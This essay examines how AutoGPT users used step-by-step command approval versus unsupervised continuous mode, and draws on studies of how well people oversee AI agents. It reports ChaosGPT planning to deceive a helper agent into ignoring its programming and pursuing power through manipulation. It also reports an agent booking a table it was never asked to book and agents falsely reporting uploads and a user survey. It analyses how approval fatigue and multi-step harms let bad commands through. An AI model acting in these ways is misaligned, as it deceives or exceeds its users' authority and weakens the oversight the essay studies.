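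## Which mode did people use, and what came of it?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AutoGPT users who chose continuous mode. Step approval was the default, and users had to add a flag at every start to avoid it, so most people who got the program running probably saw at least one approval request. Whether they kept approving each step is much less clear, because a user could answer the first request with "y -100" and not see another for the rest of the session.

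The remaining evidence is a few first-hand accounts and one famous video. They show what kinds of things happened in each mode, but not how often.

### Why there is no count

AutoGPT ran on users' own computers, and users set the mode in the command that started it, so the developers normally couldn't see which mode a user had picked. A later version contained code for reporting errors to a tracking service called Sentry. In the discussion of a proposed change, AutoGPT's *Added sentry error logging*, a reviewer pointed the contributor to the existing file containing this code, telemetry.py. Error reports could at best have covered runs that failed.

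OpenAI could in principle have estimated how often people used each mode, since every prompt went through its servers. When a user typed "y", AutoGPT put a stock phrase in its record of the session, whereas in continuous mode it left that field blank. No such estimate seems to be public.

Bug reports on GitHub look more promising, but the form for filing them had no field for the mode. Abid's *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT*, a copy of the project on Hugging Face, includes the form, which had fields for the operating system, the model, the steps to reproduce the problem, the prompt and the logs. The logs would sometimes show the mode. The form's example contains the banner "COMMAND AUTHORISED BY USER", which the program printed only after someone had answered a request. A log without the banner would be ambiguous, though, because the second command of a batch looked the same as a command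 in continuous mode.

Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, counts 37 issues that the maintainers labelled as browsing problems and 34 as limitations of the AI model, but none of the dozen most common labels concerns approval or continuous mode. The mode may have caused few complaints, or the maintainers may have filed them under "bug".

Academic researchers interviewed 16 AutoGPT users they found on GitHub. The interviews are useful for learning what people tried, but 16 users are far too few to estimate what share used each mode.

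The most useful accounts for this question would be by people who ran the program, made the mode reasonably clear and described the output. The two that come closest are by reviewers who used step approval.

### Two reviewers at the prompt

Avram Piltch, who tested AutoGPT for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, had his most successful session with an agent called WebSiteGPT. He invented a web design company, Geek-in-Chief Designs, and asked for three HTML pages: a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the company did not collect or sell user data. He also made stopping one of the goals, to make sure the run would end. The run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps.

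Piltch told readers that they could approve a hundred steps at once with "y -100". He didn't say whether he approved steps in batches himself, or how large the batches were. A batch of 100 would probably have covered his whole website run, so a reader who copied the example would in effect have been in continuous mode from their first approval.

The agent produced the three pages. But the privacy policy said the company would collect data including names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what Piltch had asked for, and the home page advertised a team of experienced developers who didn't exist. Step approval should have given him a chance to catch these errors. Each request to write a file displayed the file's entire text, so unless he approved the command as part of a batch, the false policy was on his screen at the time. It was in an unbroken string of HTML, and he doesn't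 report noticing it there.

In another session, Piltch asked for a Windows tutorial. After a first draft, the agent wrote that it would test the tutorial on a sample group of users. Piltch wondered how it could do that, but gave permission to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial based on the feedback. The text had barely changed. It still put the Start button in the bottom-left corner of the screen, although Windows 11 centres it by default, and it confused the Start menu with Start11, a separate product.

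Piltch concluded that the agent had consulted only itself, and he was probably right. But he wrote that he "said 'yes'", and AutoGPT treated the full word "yes" as typed feedback, not as approval. If he typed the word out, the "feedback received" may have been his own. More likely he typed "y" and paraphrased it for his readers, but he would have found it hard to tell the two cases apart by looking at the screen.

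His main complaint was that users couldn't intervene until an autonomous agent had finished a very long list of tasks. With AutoGPT, this was true only during a batch. At any approval request, he could have typed that the company collected no data. If a professional reviewer who answered many of these requests missed the option to type feedback or didn't think of it as a way to intervene, many other users probably did the same.

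The complaint fits BabyAGI much better. Piltch tested this similar agent for the same article, and it never asked for permission. When he requested five Windows how-tos, BabyAGI listed five, wrote the first, and then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic from two steps earlier. He stopped it with Ctrl+C. Piltch's two tests are about the closest the evidence comes to comparing supervised and unsupervised runs, since the reviewer, the models and the kind of task were roughly the same. The results don't clearly favour supervision. AutoGPT's run ended and BabyAGI's didn't, but Piltch found BabyAGI's tutorials slightly more detailed and accurate. The two programs also planned their work differently, so the approval requests may have had nothing to do with either result.

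Cosmos' *Tooling up with Auto-GPT* describes a smoother run. The writer typed one line asking for a daily digest of science news, and a newer version of the program expanded it into a name (SciDigestGPT), a role and five goals. The writer then approved each operation. Step-by-step approval was the default, but the writer says the program asked for permission "because I've asked it to do so". The writer knew the agent could also run alone and seems to have regarded supervision as a personal choice.

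After 15 minutes the agent had saved a file with ten one-line news summaries and ended the session. The writer judged that it had clearly met the first two goals and avoided the other three, which were to refine the selection using the user's feedback, keep up to date and maintain a friendly interface. That judgment was generous, because the first goal was to monitor a wide range of sources and the agent had taken everything from one website, Science News.

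Nothing in the article suggests that any single command looked wrong. Visiting a science news site and summarising an article are both reasonable steps. The problem was the steps the agent never proposed, which don't appear in approval requests. The user's best chance to object was the last request, when the agent proposed to declare the task complete. Typing "use at least three more sources" then would have kept the session going.

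### A dinner reservation in Lyon

In *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023), computer science student Clayton O'Dell describes using AutoGPT before a research trip to France. He asked it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. The agent searched, ran into dead ends, and rewrote its own code to try another search engine. Its task list also included using his email address to reserve a table. O'Dell reports that it made the booking, though he had asked it only to find a restaurant.

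If that is what happened, it's the clearest case in these accounts of an action that a user hadn't meaningfully authorised, but there are two difficulties with it.

It is unclear which mode O'Dell used. He wrote that he typed one goal and then "sat back and watched", which sounds like continuous mode. But he only learned that continuous mode existed later, when he read more of the project's website, and it alarmed him. He may have approved commands without mentioning it, or approved a batch of them at once. Possibly one of the start-up commands he pasted already contained the flag. His account therefore doesn't establish whether the agent ran unsupervised or he approved a reservation without noticing.

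It is also unclear whether AutoGPT booked the table in Lyon or only reported doing so. O'Dell doesn't mention a confirmation from the restaurant. AutoGPT had no built-in command for booking a table, although a script could have submitted a form or sent an email. Its reports of its own work were also unreliable. During Piltch's website task, its output mentioned uploading files to a server for which it had no login details, and later referred to the transfer as successful.

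O'Dell then read the warning about continuous mode and the project's advice to run AutoGPT in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the real one. Evidently because of the warning, he deleted everything he had downloaded and restarted his computer. The developers had written the warning to steer people away only from continuous mode, which O'Dell may never have turned on.

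He gave the same request to AgentGPT, an agent that ran in the browser. It returned a list of available restaurants and suggested a website for booking one. AgentGPT did only what he had asked, probably because it could do less.

### A user who preferred continuous mode

Users' own reasons for choosing continuous mode are hard to find. Cugunov (2024) gave some in *Unlocking the Power of Auto-GPT and Its Plugins*, a book for people who wanted to build on the program. His favourite use was a personal assistant that worked through several tasks and contacted him only when it had something to report or needed a decision. He wanted to get away from the way most chatbots worked, one step at a time.

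AutoGPT had no good way to contact its user, so Cugunov wrote a plugin that sent him text messages. If a message ended in three dots, the agent was only reporting and would carry on. Otherwise it was waiting for a decision or feedback. Cugunov could still step in, but the model determined when to involve him, so a command it classed as routine would run without his knowledge even if he would have objected.

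Cugunov combined this with other plugins for email and for operating a remote computer, and thought that letting the agent handle his communication was risky but "very cool". He also says that AutoGPT once negotiated competitive salaries for him on a coding project. It is unclear who the other party was, or whether they knew they were negotiating with an AI agent.

His account is some evidence of why a person might want continuous mode, because he had used the program enough to extend it and knew there were risks. It is weaker evidence of results, since he was writing a book about what AutoGPT could do and had little reason to dwell on runs that achieved nothing.

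### ChaosGPT

The best-known AutoGPT run was in continuous mode. On 5 April 2023, six days after the program's release, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of an agent whose task was to destroy humanity. Know Your Meme reports that the video got more than 119,000 views within a week.

The anonymous user had cast the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) lists the five goals and the description that came with each:

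1. Destroy humanity, which the AI regards as a threat to its own survival and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by accumulating as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media and other channels.
5. Attain immortality through continued existence, replication and evolution.

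These descriptions included motives as well as goals, so when the agent later wrote about power and destruction, it was largely elaborating on text a person had written for it.

The ChaosGPT video opened with the notice that continuous mode was on, followed by the standard warning. It then showed the goals, the user's "y" to confirm, and the agent's first thoughts. A viewer could easily take the "y" for approval of the first command and conclude that ChaosGPT was supervised, at least briefly.

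It was almost certainly something else. A copy of AutoGPT's code on Hugging Face, apparently from slightly after the video, contains a start-up question that fits the sequence. The program displayed the saved name, role and goals and asked whether to continue with the last settings ("y" or "n"). An "n" discarded the settings so the user could enter new ones, and any other answer started the agent. The question also appeared in continuous mode. The user therefore confirmed a description of the agent before the model had proposed anything, and didn't approve any individual command.

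In that copy, the question appeared only if the program found saved settings. If the version in the video worked the same way, the user had either started ChaosGPT before or prepared the settings file in advance, so the famous run may not have been the first attempt.

**What the agent did.** Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes the run in most detail. Its main steps were these:

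- The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons and learned from a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961.
- It planned a tweet about the bomb, to attract followers with an interest in such weapons.
- It started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace.
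- It made a plan to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. This failed, and the agent went back to searching Google by itself.

The Decoder also reports the reasoning that led to the other tweet. The agent wrote in its commentary that it needed more power before it could get such a bomb, and that the best way to gain power was to manipulate people within the law, starting on Twitter. The Decoder presents this as the system's own conclusion, but the fourth goal had already named social media as the means.

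A person also had to connect the agent to a public Twitter account before it could tweet, and that decision probably mattered more than the choice of mode. AutoGPT's list of commands from 4 April, the day before the video, had none for sending a tweet. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description called ChaosGPT a modified version of AutoGPT, and a tweet command may well have been one of the modifications. The later copy that Abid uploaded had the command, but its Twitter account settings were blank until the user filled them in.

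Vice reported that the agent's only impact on the world had been two tweets, from an account that had 19 followers at the time. In one, the agent asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. In the other, it called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them.

That count dates from about a day after the video, and the audience soon grew. Within a week, according to Know Your Meme, the first tweet had more than 160 likes and the second more than 400, nearly all of which must have come from people outside the original 19. On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities, but the attention it received came from the video and the press coverage and had little to do with the agent's plan for winning followers.

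Outsiders couldn't check whether an agent was still writing the tweets. In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked who could say that the agent was even running. The developer described it as an ordinary instance of AutoGPT that would stop when someone turned off the laptop. The developer also considered it closer to a troll bot than a hacker, since most critical systems have passwords and it had no special skill at getting past them. This was a fair description of an agent that could search, write files and tweet.

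Step approval would probably have changed very little. It lets users stop commands they don't want, and this user wanted a search for nuclear weapons and some menacing tweets. The user would have had to press "y" a few dozen times, which would have made the video slower. The only refusal in Vice's account came from the helper agent, which could not stop the agent that had started it.

### Loops, drift and unfinished work

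On AutoGPT's GitHub discussion board, one user described several attempts to make money with the program, most recently with a script for automated trading. The agent gathered information, wrote a trading algorithm and tested it on past data. The user thought the agent was doing well, but it always crashed before it finished. Every large project this user had tried ended in a bug or a loop.

Another user, Matěj Havlín, had tested the program for four days. He got his best results by rewriting the agent's settings around a template from his 30 years in project management, with separate parts for goals, plans, tasks and policies. His main difficulty was getting the agent to keep following the template. He thought AutoGPT spent too much effort doubting itself and repeating itself, and he wanted the program to give the model simpler instructions.

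Neither of them mentioned a mode. Judging by what the screen showed, someone approving each step would probably have noticed some of these problems sooner, but not others.

| Problem | Reported case | What an approval request would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Large projects that got stuck | The same command again, or a reworded version of it |
| Drift | An agent that left its template | A command that looked sensible unless the user compared it with the original goals |
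| Missing work | The science digest with three goals unmet | Nothing, until the agent proposed to finish |
| Invented action | A survey of users that never took place | A plan that no available command could carry out |
| Crash | The trading script | Nothing |

Step approval helped most with loops. The model had access to only part of its own history, so it sometimes repeated work, and a user who had just approved the same search twice was likely to notice a third request. In April 2023, users advised others to watch the program in case it got caught in a loop. Step approval prompted them to do this by requiring a keypress, though they could press the key without checking the request.

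Drift was harder to spot because each command could follow naturally from the one before. Suppose an agent asked to rank headphones opens a review that mentions wireless codecs, searches for codecs, and then starts a file of notes on Bluetooth standards. A user who checks only whether each command makes sense as a next step will approve all of them, and may not notice the problem until the ranking fails to appear.

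Users also sometimes approved commands they had doubts about. Piltch wondered how the agent was going to survey anyone, but gave permission and waited to see what would happen. That was sensible for a reviewer, since nothing was at stake and the result was worth writing about. But it means that a "y" in these accounts doesn't always mean the user thought the command was a good idea.

None of the accounts compares the same task in both modes. It's reasonable to infer from how the program worked that people who approved each step caught loops earlier, but there are no measurements to confirm this.

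**Bills.** Nobody in these accounts reports a large bill, though that was among the most common fears about AutoGPT. O'Dell ran the program for a couple of hours and paid less than 20 cents. He believed he was using GPT-4, but most of his calls probably went to the cheaper GPT-3.5, since 20 cents wouldn't have covered one full-length GPT-4 step in the earlier cost example. Piltch estimated that a request might cost only part of a penny. OpenAI had also given him free credit, $18 on one account and $5 on another. Such credit would have covered some of the cost of a runaway agent for anyone just trying the program out.

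He warned that BabyAGI could empty a user's account if left unattended. Some users of AutoGPT's continuous mode may have run up large bills by leaving it on overnight, but the reviewers did not, and mostly watched as it ran.

### Which runs became known

ChaosGPT's video had more than 119,000 views after a week, while the GitHub thread in which people described crashes and loops has 11 comments and 7 replies. Both are evidence of what people did with AutoGPT, but someone who learned about the program from the news would have come across only the video.

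The video showed an agent with a frightening goal explaining its plans for destruction as it went along, with a warning on the screen. Continuous mode suited the video because the attraction was a machine acting alone, and viewers would quickly tire of watching someone type "y". Few people would film or watch an agent comparing headphones, so the best-known runs probably make continuous mode look more common and more sinister than it was.

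Reviews are biased in a different way. Reviewers followed the installation instructions and tended to get the default, so their articles are mostly about step approval. They also chose short tasks with results they could show readers, stayed at the keyboard, and watched more closely than someone who wanted a chore done in the background. If careful reviewers overlooked typed feedback and approved a false privacy policy, the average user probably did no better.

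People on GitHub were more likely to write when something had broken, so their posts overstate how common crashes were. Successful routine work left hardly any trace. Commentators noticed as early as April 2023 that few people were sharing finished results. Users may have been busy, or they may have had little to share. Judging by the accounts that do exist, having little to share is probably a good part of why so few did.

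Users who let the agent run unattended and didn't film it are the least visible group. They had the most to learn from continuous mode's mistakes but were the least able to describe them, because they weren't watching. They might have returned to an empty workspace folder without knowing which command had emptied it, or to a plausible report without realizing that the agent had invented a source or two.

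## Did approving each command give users real control?

Step approval let AutoGPT's users stop any command before it ran. How much control this gave them depended on whether they could tell which commands to stop and whether they were still paying attention after dozens of requests. Nobody seems to have measured either in 2023, though people argued at the time about how much control users had. Researchers have since tested how well people supervise newer agents.

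### What step approval did well

Users who answered every request with a plain "y" saw the name and arguments of each command before it ran. They could stop a bad command they hadn't foreseen when they wrote the goals, whereas a rule written in advance covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents. One described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, normally the main disk of a Windows computer. A user could refuse that request without much expertise, as long as the agent asked first.

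Step approval also let users steer the agent because their input became part of its later context, as Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* points out. A user who noticed a misunderstanding in the third cycle could correct it there, before paying for ten more cycles of misdirected work. This only helped users who knew they could type more than "y" or "n", and at least one professional reviewer overlooked the option.

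The default was also safe if the user left the room or never read the documentation, because the agent waited for approval. Anthropic later used a similar default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called asking about every file write and shell command "a safe default", even while announcing an alternative.

Clara Shih, who ran Salesforce's customer-service software business in 2023, thought AutoGPT showed both the power and the unknown risks of generative AI. She advised companies to keep a human in the loop when using such tools. This makes most sense where a mistake could hurt someone other than the user, such as an email to the wrong customer, which a company can't take back. Her advice was looser than step approval, however, because an employee who typed "y -100" to approve 100 commands in advance would still have been in the loop in some sense.

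Some experimental evidence supports having a person supervise an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they simply ended the task when it did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. AutoGPT users probably had the same difficulty, since the approval request drew their attention to the proposed command and away from better ones the agent hadn't proposed.

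### Commands that are hard to judge

To approve a command sensibly, a user has to predict what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including some about weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems "~" also stands for the user's home directory, which the agent deleted instead. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice that the command didn't mark "~" as part of a file name.

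In 31 of the reports, an approval request gave the user too little information to make an informed decision about the command. For example, a request to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Automatic approval contributed to the problems in 80 reports. These counts don't establish which arrangement is safer, because Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of problems, and nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ran without them.

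AutoGPT's users had an easier job in some ways, because most of its commands had a fairly clear purpose. Someone with no programming experience could judge a search for headphones, but a request to run a Python file was as hard to judge as the setup script.

### Harm spread over several steps

A command can be harmless by itself and still complete something the user ruled out. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the final request that the file contains the raw rows.

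An experiment with 80 volunteers tested how much the design of the approval request mattered. Each volunteer saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's original instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
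| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people also took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance because each group had only 20 people.

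AutoGPT's request was closest to the second screen because it included the arguments. A user could get closer to the third by scrolling up to find the goals and earlier commands. Someone who had approved every step individually would also have approved the one that put the raw rows in the file, and might remember it. With batch approval, the agent could have taken that step while the user was doing something else.

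Users may find a whole plan easier to judge than a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap may be because people have more preferences about a plan than about a routine command. Still, it suggests that the same users push back when they can evaluate what they are asked to approve. AutoGPT displayed a plan in every cycle but asked users to approve only the next command.

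### Why "y" was the easiest answer

AutoGPT users could approve a command by typing one letter, but to refuse it and continue, they had to type feedback and review a new proposal. This made approval the natural choice when a command looked slightly wrong but probably harmless.

Repetition made this worse. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve repeated prompts with less and less attention, and it resembles a problem that computer security researchers studied long before AutoGPT. Hossain and colleagues summarise three older studies. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to or understood permission screens when installing apps. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

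AutoGPT's design was poor by this standard. It showed approval requests for web searches and file deletions in the same layout and colour. Search requests appeared far more often, so users had plenty of practice at approving requests that didn't matter.

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues ran a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

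- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

The true figures for skimming and carelessness are probably higher, since people were describing their own diligence. But 76.6% also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If AutoGPT's users did the same, they may have approved searches without reading them closely but still stopped to read when "delete_file" appeared. Fatigue is less of a problem if dangerous requests look different enough for users to notice and read them.

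*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity had identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

### The cost of waiting

People use agents to avoid doing every step themselves. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approval defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A participant in an experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather do the task themselves than have to check every step.

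In Hossain and colleagues' study, the people who saw the exact arguments took a median of 23.4 seconds per decision. At that pace, fifty requests would add almost 20 minutes to the time the agent needs to work. The user also has to be there when each request appears, which can be more of a burden than reading it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

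This objection is strong for a long, low-risk task, such as comparing thirty pairs of headphones, but weaker for a short task or one in which a single bad step would be expensive. In April 2023, waiting for approval also saved some people time and money, because the agent was so unreliable that it could easily run unsupervised for ten minutes and produce nothing useful.

Users who check an agent less often can still check it before the end of the task. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, once with checks at intervals and once with a single check after the task. With the intermediate checks, people finished 13.54% faster on average, and 81% preferred them. The checks evidently took less time than people saved by not having to redo work built on an early mistake.

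Zhou and colleagues' study doesn't necessarily support AutoGPT's batches, because its participants checked the work done so far, whereas AutoGPT's approval request at the end of a batch covered only the next command.

### A simple model of batch approval

Suppose that a run contains one harmful command, which is equally likely to come at any point, and that the user approves commands in batches of N. The user sees only the first command of each batch before it runs, so the chance that the harmful command is one they get to review is 1/N. They read a given request with probability r. If they read it, they recognise the harm with probability d. The chance of stopping the command is therefore:

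r × d × 1/N = rd/N

The results below are for a user who reads every request (r = 1) and recognises harm 80% of the time (d = 0.8).

| Batch size (N) | Chance of stopping the harmful command |
|---|---|
| 1, the same as plain "y" | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.008 |

Approving commands in batches of ten, instead of one at a time with "y", removes nine-tenths of the protection. A user who answers every request separately but reads only one in ten loses just as much, since r is then 0.1 and N is 1. This user looks much more careful than the one who approves in batches, and would have the "COMMAND AUTHORISED BY USER" banners as evidence, but is no better protected.

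The formula leaves out the user's ability to stop a batch that is already running. If a user who hasn't reviewed a harmful command still has a probability i of stopping it in time, the total probability of stopping it becomes rd/N + i(N − 1)/N. With i at 0.1 and batches of ten, the user stops the command with probability 0.17 instead of 0.08. As N grows, the total approaches i, which is the probability in continuous mode.

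When early AutoGPT ran commands without asking for approval, the user probably had almost no chance of stopping a sudden harm, such as a deleted file. The program ran each command as soon as it displayed it, so the user would have had to see the harm coming in the plan from an earlier cycle. Slow harms were easier to stop. Someone watching an agent repeat the same search could press Ctrl+C after the third repeat and prevent most of the harm, though they would lose the session.

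Harmful commands don't occur at random. Users presumably approve batches when the next few steps look routine, which makes batches safer than the formula implies. But agents tend to do research first and change files later, so a batch approved on the basis of a harmless search can include the riskier file changes that follow.

The value of d also varies a lot with the kind of harm. It is close to 1 for deleting the C drive and could be close to 0 for running a script when the request shows only a file name. An average of 0.8 would hide that step approval gives almost no protection against some of the worst commands. If there are three harmful commands, a user with an 80% chance of stopping each will stop all three only about half the time.

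The formula treats the reviewer's reliability, r, as fixed, but evidence on repeated warnings suggests that it falls as requests pile up. Turan (2026) simulated this decline in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the program requested approval for all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it requested approval for only 64% of the actions, 42% got through. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people.

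Even if the curve is right, it doesn't support AutoGPT's batches. Asking less often helps only if the skipped requests are mostly for harmless commands. Turan's program used estimates of risk to choose which actions to ask about, whereas "y -N" skipped the requests for whatever commands came next. If the same curve applied to a run of 100 commands, and the user recognised every harmful command while fresh, reviewing them one at a time with plain "y" would stop a randomly placed harmful command about 56% of the time, despite the fatigue. Batches of four would keep the user fresh throughout, with only 25 requests, but would stop the command 25% of the time.

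### How often people catch a harmful command

Claude Code users approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people are clicking through without thinking. They may be, but the figure doesn't prove it, because an attentive user would also approve 99% of commands if 99 out of 100 were fine.

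A better test is to insert a harmful request and see who notices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

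If rd is replaced with 0.136 in the model above, approving commands one at a time with "y" stops about one harmful command in seven, and approving them in batches of ten stops about one in 74. A user who read only one request in five, but caught 80% of the harmful commands among those, would stop 16% overall, slightly more than the testers did. But there is little reason to think that fewer requests would make people that careful. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even near the beginning, so fatigue explains only part of their poor result.

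The exact number should be treated with caution because the testers had none of their own files at stake and may have trusted the people running the study not to let them do damage. Some of the decline may also reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click through quickly get there sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support making an automated reviewer the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about the announcement, Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue was real but wanted more independent verification of the company's claims about how well the automated reviewer resisted prompt injection.

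People did better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required.

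Approval rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many would probably welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about two-thirds of the overreach. Only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling. The difference suggests that some approvals Yan counted as failures were people changing their minds about what they wanted, which is a legitimate use of an approval request.

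| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact arguments shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 56.7% |

The two higher results come from studies in which participants had only to review requests, and a large share of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were working on another task, and the dangerous command came after a run of ordinary ones. Most AutoGPT users were in a similar position to Anthropic's testers. A curious first-time user might have done much better than 13.6%, but probably not throughout a long session.

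People were also poor judges of their own control. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs tested, including one that blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which covers three user studies, people missed small but important errors when they read through an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An AutoGPT user's feeling of control after approving fifty commands therefore isn't good evidence that the user was in control.

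Approval also fails in real work. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so neither number shows how often accidents happen in general. But in some of the sessions with manual approval, a person probably had the harmful command on screen and approved it.

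This evidence is mostly about how rarely people review actions carefully, and it doesn't show that careful approval is useless. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action might lose protection by switching to its automated reviewer.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users eventually stop approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off, according to the company's later figures.

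Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

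Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still passed without one. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So people mostly interrupted to steer the agent, as AutoGPT's users could do by typing feedback. This doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous command, which can finish in less than a second.

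Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it benefits from that conclusion, but its data do support part of it. Even if a rule required approval, people could still press the key without reading the command.

The argument only works if users have a good alternative, and AutoGPT's users didn't have one. If they switched from approving each command to monitoring the agent, they lost the ability to steer it.

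### How AutoGPT's users may have differed

How people used Claude Code in 2026 is imperfect evidence of how they used AutoGPT three years earlier. Some differences between the two cases suggest that AutoGPT's users paid more attention, and others suggest that they paid less.

AutoGPT was new, and many people ran it to see what it would do, so they had more reason to read its output than someone on their seven-hundredth coding session. Few of them can have used it long enough to develop the same habits. AutoGPT also made more obvious mistakes, which gave them more reason to refuse its commands. An approval rate of 97% would have been hard to justify for an agent that regularly got stuck in loops.

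But AutoGPT also asked about more things that didn't matter. Claude Code reads and searches files without asking. Until August 2026, when an automated reviewer became the default on several plans, it normally asked users about changes and commands. AutoGPT asked before every search and every web page, so a smaller share of its requests were risky. Its users could probably judge a search better than a shell command, but many were less likely than a professional developer to spot a problem in a Python script.

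Mistakes were also harder to catch afterwards. Developers can test an agent's code and often restore an earlier version if something breaks. Anthropic points out that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that people in other fields may be slower to move away from approving each step. A market research report can't be tested the way code can. If AutoGPT invented a price, the user had to look up the real one to catch the mistake, since approving the command that wrote the price to a file didn't verify it.

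AutoGPT's users probably started out more attentive than the testers in Anthropic's study and became less so within a session, though we can only guess how quickly. An approval rate from 2023 would help, but it wouldn't show how many people who typed "y" had read the request.

### Letting weak agents run early

In April 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *On AutoGPT* that it was good for people to be building agents already, because the agents were still too weak to do much damage.

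He would have preferred AI systems that weren't agents at all, but saw no hope that people would leave them that way. ChaosGPT had already shown that someone would give an agent the worst instructions they could think of. If people were going to turn models into agents anyway, he reasoned, it was better to start with weak models. Agents would then become more capable gradually, giving society warnings and chances to correct mistakes. The alternative was an "agent overhang", in which very capable models appeared first and someone turned them into agents all at once.

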